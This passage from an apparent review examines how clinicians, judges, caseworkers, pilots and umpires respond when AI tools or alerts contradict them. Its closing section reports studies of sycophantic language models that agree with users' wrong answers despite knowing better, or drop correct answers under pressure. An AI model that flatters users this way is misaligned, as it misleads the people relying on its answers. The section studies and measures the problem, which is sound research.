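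Some cancers are also more valuable to find than others. Of the ten cancers that only the AI system flagged in the German study, nine were invasive, and all nine were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Some of them might never have harmed the patient, and the benefit of finding those (B in the break-even formula) would be small or even negative.

Researchers need to follow the women for years to learn which dismissed flags were right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from two British screening centres, so the researchers already knew which women had developed cancer within the next 39 months. They replaced the second human reader with an AI system and had 22 readers, working in pairs, settle the disagreements.

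The pairs correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI system's 3,124 false flags (74%). They also overruled 93 flags on women who had cancer or later developed it. Radiologists in ordinary screening had missed 80 of these cancers, which were found between screenings or at the next one. The AI system and the first reader together had flagged about a third of such cancers, but only 8% to 9% were still flagged after the pairs made their decisions. The pairs therefore discarded most of the potential for earlier detection.

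Many of the 93 dismissals were more reasonable than they look. The researchers could compare the AI system's marks with the true location of the cancer for 84 of the women. In 36 of these cases the marks were in the wrong place, so a reader who rejected them was right about the marked spot. In another 20, the system marked both the cancer and healthy tissue. The readers could also often consult earlier mammograms, which the system did not analyse, and an unchanged shadow is less worrying than a new one. In the remaining cases, the readers may simply have been wrong.

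Panels also dismiss correct suspicions raised by people. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes a Swiss programme in which radiologists had already noticed and discussed an abnormality in 26.1% of the women whose cancer appeared between screenings. They had investigated 13.5% of the women further without finding cancer, so accepting a correct flag does not guarantee an earlier diagnosis.

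A cutoff for flagging mammograms that works on old images may not work in a clinic. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, British researchers ran the same version of the Google system on live cases at 12 sites and had to recalibrate it because the new data differed from the old.

### Drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software contradicts doctors more often than any screening program does. In the 2014 paper *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues examined about two million outpatient prescriptions. The software raised an alert on 8% of them, and prescribers overrode 53% of the alerts. Reviewers judged a sample of the overrides and found about 53% appropriate. If the sample was representative, prescribers rightly rejected about 28 of every 100 alerts and wrongly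 rejected about 25.

The average combines very different types of alert. Prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function, but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Prescribers therefore overrode a mostly useful type of alert about as often as a mostly useless one. A high override rate alone does not show whether the alerts are bad or doctors have stopped reading them. The reviewers looked only at overrides, so the study does not measure how often doctors followed a false alert and gave up a good prescription.

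Ancker and colleagues measured alert fatigue more directly in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017). They followed 112 primary care clinicians who received reminders about recommended care as well as drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit. They also accepted fewer when a larger share of the reminders were repeats. Visits with many reminders often involve sicker patients and leave less time for each problem, which may account for some of the drop. Clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, so they were apparently not just tiring of alerts in general.

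If the reminders caused the whole drop, adding more would soon reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician accepts a single reminder 40% of the time, and each extra reminder lowers the acceptance of all of them by 30%. She would then act on an average of 0.40 reminders per visit with one reminder, 0.56 with two and 0.59 with three. With four, the average would fall to 0.55, so the fourth reminder would do harm even if its advice were correct.

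## Evidence from courts, child protection, aviation and sport

Most of the clinical studies concern diagnosis, where a right answer already exists when the doctor decides. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial has to predict what that person will do, and a child-protection worker has to predict whether a child will come to harm. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have studied automation bias mainly in diagnostic tasks. In prediction tasks, they have more often described the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Professionals who make predictions may therefore be less likely than doctors to abandon a correct judgment when a tool disagrees, but also less likely to let it correct a wrong one.

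### Bail decisions in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, the risk that they will commit a new crime, and the risk that they will commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

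Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), analysed 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial of the tool, about 40% of the cases the trial enrolled. The judge saw the tool's assessment, including its recommendation, in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, so they could compare how often her decisions differed from it. They differed in 30.1% of the cases where she did not see the recommendation and 24.5% of the cases where she did. The table, calculated from their published counts, shows that she moved towards the recommendation in both directions.

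| Recommendation | Cash bail imposed, recommendation hidden | Cash bail imposed, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

Showing the judge the recommendation removed about a fifth of her disagreements with it. In the clinical studies, endoscopists and general practitioners gave way roughly a third of the time when they were contradicted. The comparison is loose because the trial did not record the judge's view before she saw the recommendation. The one-fifth figure is also a net difference between two groups of cases and combines good recommendations with bad ones.

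The judge's accuracy did not measurably change. This is unsurprising, because on balance the recommendation altered only about 6 decisions in 100, and presumably improved some of them. The judge also had little to gain from the tool, since following every recommendation would have meant imposing unnecessary cash bail more often than she did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the best policy would be to show the assessment only for people with high scores on all three risks, and that this would lower the error rate by only one percentage point.

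### Why a judge's errors are hard to observe

If a judge releases someone on a signature bond and the police arrest that person again, her error is recorded, but if she requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. Some people pay cash bail and go home instead of being detained, but paying still changes their situation enough that their behavior doesn't show what they would have done on a signature bond.

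Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 people's cases with a tool's recommendation and 1,000 without it, and that the same unknown number in each group, N, would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. Of these N people, she releases 600 without the recommendation and 580 with it. Researchers can count them because they were released and committed no new crime. She has therefore imposed unnecessary cash bail on N − 600 people without the recommendation and N − 580 with it, so the recommendation has led to 20 more unnecessary bail decisions, whatever N is. This method shows whether a tool makes a judge more or less accurate overall, but not who was right in any particular disagreement, so researchers can't count how often the tool led her to change a correct decision to a wrong one.

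More fundamentally, an "error" in this analysis may not be a bad decision. About a quarter of the people in the trial went on to commit a new crime. A judge who releases someone with a one-in-four risk may be deciding well, given what bail would cost that person, yet the analysis counts a quarter of such decisions as errors. A doctor could not similarly justify sending home a patient with a one-in-four chance of cancer.

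*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of studies on AI and judges, also concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study in which judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores, and used the scores less over time. Those judges may have been ignoring good advice. They may also have thought that young people deserve a second chance, which is not a factor in a risk score.

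How far a judge follows wrong advice can depend on whether it is too lenient or too severe. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research from Maryland, where human errors had led to wrong figures in sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly severe. A single harmful switch rate, w in the break-even formula, would hide this difference.

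### A screening tool that showed the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk that the child will end up in foster care is high enough, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

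For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong data into the tool, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most of the scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Nobody could have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant deliberately misleading people about children at risk.

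Workers investigated 66% of all the calls marked as mandatory, and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They would probably have investigated many of the mistakenly marked calls anyway, so the 57% probably overstates the rate of commission errors. Before the tool existed, workers investigated about 45% of all calls, and 58% of those that would have qualified for the mark. If the mistakenly marked calls were at least as worrying as an average call, the mark added no more than about 12 investigations per 100 of them.

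Scores that were too low did even less harm. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to investigate more of the underrated calls, because more than half of the families in those investigations went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in the same range.

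De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the workers may not have noticed any. They had listened to the call and could open the records that the tool had failed to read, so they could reach a sensible decision without suspecting that the score was wrong. This makes the fault an unusually easy test, because it was unrelated to how hard a case was for the workers.

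The study also counts a score as wrong if it differs from the correctly calculated score, which may itself have been a poor prediction. It does not record what workers intended to do before they saw the score, so it cannot provide a harmful switch rate.

### Better decisions without following the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted placement in foster care. Teams did so in at least 73% of cases. The trial involved about 170 workers, whereas the Dane County data, as Grimon and Mills note, come from one judge.

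Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, so the benefit is probably real, but one trial with p-values this close to the usual 0.05 cutoff isn't conclusive.

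The teams investigated about 30% of families whether or not they could see the score. Seeing it changed which families they chose within each range of scores, but they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it, and the children the teams did not investigate had fewer hospital visits related to harm afterwards.

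The score probably helped by saving the teams work. It condensed a family's history into a number but did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. When teams had the score, their notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which the notes expressed uncertainty. The researchers estimated that a rule forcing the teams to investigate high-scoring children would have done worse.

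The tool gave no recommendation, and the study reports no decision made before the team saw the score, so it did not test contradiction. It shows that an AI system can improve experts' decisions without telling them that they are wrong. Designers who want a system to object more often should compare objecting with showing only a score, as well as with giving no output.

A risk score influenced decisions more directly in a Northampton County trial. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised whether supervisors saw the score for 4,752 child referrals. When supervisors saw it, more of the highest-risk children received services or went into foster care, little changed for the others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The two trials differ in who saw the score and for what decision, which may explain why only one group's decisions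 moved towards it.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool gave too much weight to the past. That is a fair criticism of these tools, but caseworkers can make it whenever they disagree with a score, even when the score is right.

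### False warnings in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights. The automation sometimes failed to report a problem, which could lead to an omission error, or reported one falsely, which could lead to a commission error.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known scenario, in which a warning display falsely reported an engine fire during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would also show on five other indicators, but virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Nobody recorded the pilots' judgement before the warning, but they had no reason to suspect a fire until then, so their responses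 come close to harmful switches.

Shutting down an engine is a reasonable response to a possible fire. An airliner can continue without one of its engines, and a real fire could destroy the aircraft, so by the break-even formula a pilot should act even if the warning is probably false. But checking the other indicators would have taken little time, which weakens this defence. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may have played a part. A pilot who has not been following events closely may suspect that he has missed something before he suspects that the computer is wrong.

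In later experiments with students and professional pilots, the same researchers found that two-person crews were still biased, even after training in how to verify what the automation reported.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students. The students steered a simulated aircraft while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid, which failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. Those students knew the aid could make mistakes and the gauges were always accurate.

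Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They put the aid's accuracy at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, so excessive faith in it does not explain these errors. The aid still helped them overall, because they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed.

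### Tennis umpires under review

Tennis, unlike the other fields, has a nearly perfect record of what the expert first decided and who was right. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge an umpire's call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye, with an average error of 3.6 mm, then showed on a large screen where the ball had landed, and its result was final. Hawk-Eye had tracked balls at some tournaments before players could challenge, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) could compare umpires' original calls with and without the threat of review. The study reconstructed those calls for 698 men's matches from ball positions, challenge records and videos.

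The prospect of public correction by Hawk-Eye changed umpires' calls. They could not make a harmful switch, because they made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result and could not reject it. Before the review system existed, umpires wrongly called "in" 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. Afterwards, that rate rose by about 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of wrong "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside the line fell by 4.1 points.

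Almog and colleagues attribute this shift to what happens after a successful challenge. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball "in", the correction decides the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must also decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Umpires apparently came to prefer wrong "in" calls because having them corrected was less awkward.

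The main weakness of the comparison is that tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and could have been due to chance. But evidence from within matches supports their interpretation. Umpires were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye had overturned an "out" call than after it had upheld one. Almog and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies of baseball's new challenge system, in which umpires adjusted their decisions during games.

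Umpires showed no sign of taking less care because a machine would catch their mistakes. Their overall error rate on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance.

The break-even formula treats the expert's own accuracy as fixed, but the evidence from umpires shows that contradicting experts can change their accuracy, even when the contradictions are correct. Suppose a hospital's AI system alerts radiologists when they miss a cancer but not when they recall a healthy woman. The radiologists may start to recall more healthy women to avoid the alerts. A study that only counted how often they changed a decision after an alert would not detect this.

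### Information, time and accountability

Experts in all these fields had other information to check the machine against, but not all of them used it. Allegheny's call workers, who had already heard the allegation before they considered the score, resisted many wrong scores. Almost all the pilots obeyed a false fire warning, which they had to look at other indicators to check. Most of the medical students in the prescribing experiment also followed false warnings, which they had to look up each drug to check. Information that experts have already taken in seems to protect them from the machine's errors better than information they would have to look for.

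Time pressure probably adds to this difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. A fire warning seems to require immediate action, and the gauges in Skitka's experiment reset after ten seconds. The Colorado teams had minutes to discuss each family, and spent at least 15 minutes on about one in four. But the fields also differ in many other ways, so the contrast could have other causes.

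Accountability can make experts either less or more likely to defer to a recommendation. In research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. But following an official recommendation can also protect experts from blame. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Albright in which recommendations for lenient bail changed judges' decisions even though the information about risk stayed the same. If the released person commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, while a judge who released someone against a recommendation for bail would have to defend that choice alone. A doctor who overrides a correct AI warning may face the same problem in court.

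## Interviews, surveys and mock-jury studies

An expert might give in to an AI system because they fear blame, doubt their own judgment, are in a hurry or trust the software too much, and accuracy figures cannot show which reason applies. To learn the reasons, researchers watch professionals at work, ask them to think aloud or interview them afterwards. These methods rarely show how often decisions get worse, because the samples are small and many cases have no confirmed answer.

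### Radiologists and unexplained results

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The researchers observed more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months and held 33 interviews. Each department had an AI tool that had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests, but none of the tools gave reasons for its results. The radiologists judged each image before looking at the tool's result, which usually differed from their own judgment.

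Only the chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, regularly changed their minds. The tool gave no reasons for its marks. When it marked a spot they had not noted, they looked for the reason themselves by zooming in, scrolling back and forth through the surrounding tissue, changing the contrast and checking earlier scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks this way, accepted two and rejected the third. Another recognised two marks as harmless bits of bone.

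The breast radiologists usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. They each assessed over 100 patients a day, at less than three minutes per case, and the tool kept marking scars and harmless calcium deposits that they had already considered. They also would not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had left a suspicious area unmarked.

The third department estimated children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in a textbook. One radiologist judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She checked the same X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer.

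Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that experts investigate a disagreement if the tool can reduce a real uncertainty and they have time and enough other evidence to consult. A chest radiologist can re-examine a CT scan in many ways, but a single X-ray of a hand provides little evidence for checking the tool's result. Explanations may help when other evidence is limited. Clinicians in Norway and Egypt interviewed for *Unlocking the black box* questioned AI results more closely when they could get explanations.

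Lebovitz and colleagues clearly prefer the chest radiologists' approach, but they had no long-term patient data, so they could not tell whether the other departments' refusals caused harm. Dismissing a tool that repeatedly marks old scars may be a sensible use of three minutes. Such refusals are still a bad sign for designers, because if experts ignore nearly every objection, the break-even formula implies that the system should stay silent however high its confidence.

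### How physicians settle a conflict

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (2020), Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 47 novice physicians, more than half of them medical students, to think aloud as they diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The novices saw a CT scan and a table of lung measurements. The researchers told them that the AI system was 90% accurate, but gave each of them one correct and one incorrect piece of AI advice.

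The novices were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. The researchers also used the novices' remarks to work out what each had concluded before noticing a conflict. Of the 44 who saw the wrong advice, 36 started with the right diagnosis, but only 24 gave the right diagnosis at the end. So at least 12 of the 36, or a third, made a harmful switch, which is close to the rates for the endoscopists and general practitioners in earlier sections.

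Yielding was reasonable given what the novices had heard. If a physician is right 77% of the time and a system 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the system is right in about 73% of their disagreements. The novices could not have known that half the advice was wrong.

The recordings revealed six ways of handling a conflict.

| What the physician did | Whose reasoning the physician checked | When the final diagnosis was right |
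|---|---|---|
| Kept the first diagnosis without checking | Nobody's | If the first diagnosis was right |
| Adopted the AI system's diagnosis without checking | Nobody's | If the AI system was right |
| Went back over the first diagnosis | The physician's | If the first diagnosis was right |
| Looked for evidence to support the AI system | The AI system's | If the AI system was right |
| Looked for a reason why the AI system had failed | The AI system's | If the first diagnosis was right |
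| Weighed both diagnoses against the data | Both | Usually |

In five of the six, the result depends on who happened to be right at the start, even though three of those five involve extra checking. One participant saw clear signs of COPD, noticed that the AI system had ruled it out, and talked himself into a milder, wrong diagnosis of emphysema, a kind of lung damage that seemed compatible with both views. Another participant rejected wrong advice because she thought an odd lung measurement had misled the system. The measurement was fine, and she would have been able to reject correct advice for the same reason.

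Physicians who simply adopted the AI system's diagnosis were the least confident in their final answers, and half of them would have liked to ask a human expert. Some switches from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one may therefore be guesses by physicians who are still unsure, and a quick call to a colleague might prevent them.

Weighing both diagnoses probably worked so well partly because the researchers chose unambiguous cases. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the right diagnosis, so anyone who rechecked them carefully had a good chance of discovering that the advice was wrong. When a scan is hard to read, careful rechecking might not reveal the error.

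Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 experienced radiologists. Ten were right without advice, ten with correct advice and eight with incorrect advice. They ignored the AI system more often than the novices did, including when it was right. The group is too small for firm conclusions about accuracy, but it illustrates how people who resist bad advice can also reject good advice. A separate group of 21 novices, who saw the advice only after the other data, also ignored it more often. This supports the concern that experts become more stubborn when they make a judgment before seeing the advice.

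### Accepting part of the advice

A doctor can accept part of a treatment plan, unlike a diagnosis of COPD, which is either right or wrong. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each considered four real cases, three of them with recommendations from an AI model. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done, and nobody knew which treatment would have been best.

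Seven clinicians ignored the model every time. Three either accepted or rejected each recommendation in full, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve negotiated, as the researchers put it, by taking the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, changing a dose or delaying part of the treatment. One planned to give fluids first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the fluids had not worked. Seniority did not seem to explain these differences.

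Clinicians chose the model's exact combination in 42% of cases when they saw its recommendation and 33% when they did not. Their agreement with the choice that most senior doctors made without AI was 50% when they saw the recommendation and 63% when they did not. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only 6 fully matched the model's. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that experts who see a conflicting recommendation can move away from the usual treatment without fully adopting the recommended one. A study that counts only complete switches would miss this effect, which could matter for patients because a mixture of two reasonable plans may be better or worse than either. The clinical officers in Kenya also followed most red alerts only in part.

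Eleven of the intensive-care clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if the AI disagreed with him about fluids, he would raise the patient's legs, do an ultrasound and decide based on the result. Where such a quick test exists, the AI's disagreement can be useful even if the expert does not trust the system, because it prompts her to check.

### What users' opinions leave out

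In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice on request. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Staff rated 31% of the responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. Yet Agweyu and colleagues reported potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the visits they reviewed. The samples differ, and staff may have rated mainly the responses they liked. Still, staff probably failed to recognise some of the bad advice.

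Interviews, like Penda's safety reports, are more likely to reveal cases in which an alert helped an officer than cases in which a false alert misled one. For example, the officer who found a baby's heart defect after a yellow alert told Michigan Public that the child "would have just gone home" on any other day. Every clinician who answered Korom and colleagues' survey about the later version said it had improved their care, but this is weak evidence of accuracy for the same reason.

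The officers' behavior is more informative than their ratings. They often skipped the program when a case looked familiar, and Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfidence can keep clinicians from asking for help. After officers complained about long answers, Penda added a summary of no more than one paragraph. Officers chose it for 61% of requests, compared with 15% for the multi-paragraph version. An objection that interrupts a consultation should probably be at least as short as the summary.

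### Blame for overruling the system

A chest radiologist who used the lung-cancer tool told Lebovitz and colleagues that "at the end of the day, you're still responsible." Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment, has tested how an AI system affects potential jurors' views of that responsibility. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people read about a malpractice case and judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

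Participants blamed the radiologist more if an AI system had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. When it had, 72.9% judged against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which develops such systems. Participants were more lenient if they learned how often the system made mistakes, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports. They were also less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI system had missed the abnormality too, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

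The radiologist in these cases was always wrong, but the results also matter to radiologists who are right, because they cannot be certain they are right when they decide. A radiologist gains nothing by rejecting a false alarm, but if she rejects a true one, the patient's lawyer can cite the AI system's finding. Ordering another scan protects her either way, and the patient bears most of the burden if the scan was unnecessary.

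A simple calculation suggests how large this effect might be. Suppose a radiologist considers only her own interests, and the time and trouble of an unnecessary scan are 2% as bad for her as the personal loss she expects from a missed bleed. She will order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 2%. Now suppose jurors would blame her for a missed bleed 55% of the time if she had worked alone and 73% of the time if an AI system had flagged it. The flag would raise her expected loss by a third and lower her threshold to 1.5%, which would change her decision for only a narrow range of patients. If the flag also made a lawsuit twice as likely, the threshold would fall to about 0.75%.

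Liability can also encourage experts to defer to an AI system that finds nothing. Jurors are likely to be more sympathetic to a radiologist who suspected a bleed but dropped the idea because the system disagreed than to one who missed a bleed the system had flagged. The breast radiologists' refusal to cancel biopsies shows that not every expert relies on this protection.

There is little direct evidence that fear of blame changes what radiologists do. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists sent more healthy patients for a scan when they thought the AI result would stay on file, but the difference was only about two readings in 40. The jury studies are limited because real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and both could change how they view a disagreement with an AI system.

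### Protecting experts who disagree

Hospitals may reduce the blame radiologists face by changing how they use AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed while using AI. Nearly 75% of those told that the radiologist had read the scan only once found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those told that the radiologist had read it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the true gap is plausibly between 11 and 33 percentage points. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for effort.

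One of the researchers, the law professor Brian Sheppard, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals could use such findings when deciding how their doctors should work. But the procedure that looks best to jurors may not produce the best decisions. A second reading takes time, and the trial of physicians and GPT-4 by Everett and colleagues found no advantage in judging a case before seeing the AI system's opinion. Telling jurors the system's false-alarm rate seems a safer remedy, because it would also help radiologists decide how seriously to take the system's findings.

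Experts may also worry about what patients think. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Participants rated the technician lower for making a mistake, even though the technician then corrected it and completed the scan successfully. In the versions where AI helped to correct the mistake, participants' trust in the AI hardly depended on the technician's performance. They thought the technician more expert when the AI monitored every scan automatically than when the technician had to ask it for help. Because the AI was always right, the study does not show how patients would judge an expert who rejects a false objection. But it suggests a system should raise its objections privately where possible, so that the expert can consider them without seeming less competent to the patient.

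Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that requiring professionals to explain why they overrule an AI system might lead them to examine its results more carefully. A radiologist with good reasons would also have a record of them to show in court. But a rule that applies only to disagreement makes the system's false findings harder to reject, as with prescribing alerts. Hospitals could avoid this by also requiring a reason whenever an expert changes her judgement to match the system's.

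## Tests of language models trained to resist agreement

A language model trained against sycophancy may also start to reject true statements, a side effect called over-correction. It may then contradict experts who are right. Most tests of this problem use trivia or exam questions. They use small models that anyone can download, because researchers can retrain these models and examine their inner workings.

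### How the training works

Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, adjusts a model to make it more likely to produce the better of two replies to a prompt. To reduce sycophancy, developers use prompts in which a user states a false belief, and mark the reply that corrects the user as better than the one that agrees.

If every user in the training data is wrong, a model can learn to disagree every time without checking any facts. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) addresses this by making two prompts from each trivia question. The user suggests a wrong answer in one and the right answer in the other, and asks in the same words whether it is correct. The better reply disagrees with the wrong answer and agrees with the right one, so a model that always disagreed would choose the worse reply half the time. Training on 1,000 of these pairs cut sycophantic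 agreement in two small models, from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

A small amount of training can have a large effect because the models often already have the knowledge they need. When Pandey disabled a small set of components in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with wrong users almost three times as often but judged isolated statements as accurately as before. Pandey concludes that these models detect the user's error and agree anyway. The same training would probably help less with a difficult diagnosis, where the model may lack the knowledge to judge whether the doctor is right.

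In balanced pairs, users are also wrong half the time, far more often than experts are in routine work. If a model learned this error rate, most of its objections to such experts could be false, as in the earlier example of an expert who errs in 5% of cases. Developers of a medical model may therefore need training data in which most users are right.

### Rejecting valid corrections

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested directly for over-correction in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had a user suggest the right answer but add "I am not sure". The table shows how often three small models accepted the correction.

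| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining, prompt to think step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Reward for the right final answer | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| Reward for the answer and for each useful reasoning step | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

The last row shows Beigi and colleagues' own method. It explores many lines of reasoning for each question and measures how much each step reduces the model's uncertainty about the right answer. The model then learns from these scores as well as from the final result.

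Models that learned from examples of disagreement rejected more than half of the valid corrections. When the user's suggestion was wrong, they answered correctly only 20% to 24% of the time, compared with 43% to 50% for the models rewarded for reasoning. Training can therefore make a model less sycophantic without making it reject so many valid corrections.

The test does not include the original models without a special prompt, so it can't show exactly how much the fine-tuning reduced acceptance of valid corrections. The acceptance rate is also an incomplete measure, because a model that accepted every correction would score 100%. The models that reasoned step by step accepted most valid corrections, but also most false ones.

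Developers can also try to reduce sycophancy by giving the model a written instruction, which is cheaper than retraining but has side effects. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested such an instruction on questions in which the user held a false belief. In several settings, the instruction reduced the share of right answers that the false belief turned into wrong ones, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when two of the models, DeepSeek and Doubao, answered without a reasoning phase, it also turned about a fifth of their right answers into expressions of uncertainty. Because the users in this test were all wrong, the instruction made the models less firm in some correct disagreements.

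### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

A good model should hold its answer when a user merely objects and change it when the user supplies a good reason. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the two separately:

- yielding rate = right answers abandoned after bare pressure ÷ all right first answers
- updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence ÷ all wrong first answers

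The ideal model has a yielding rate of 0 and an updating rate of 1. The two rates resemble those for harmful and helpful switches by experts, but here the model changes its answer.

Ma and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. When the user pressured a model by suggesting a wrong answer and asking if it was sure, three of the models abandoned 50% to 74% of their right answers, and Qwen3-8B abandoned 17%. When the user supplied evidence in a reference note, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers, compared with 40% to 56% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. A doctor who types in a fact from memory may therefore correct a model less often than one who pastes in the guideline.

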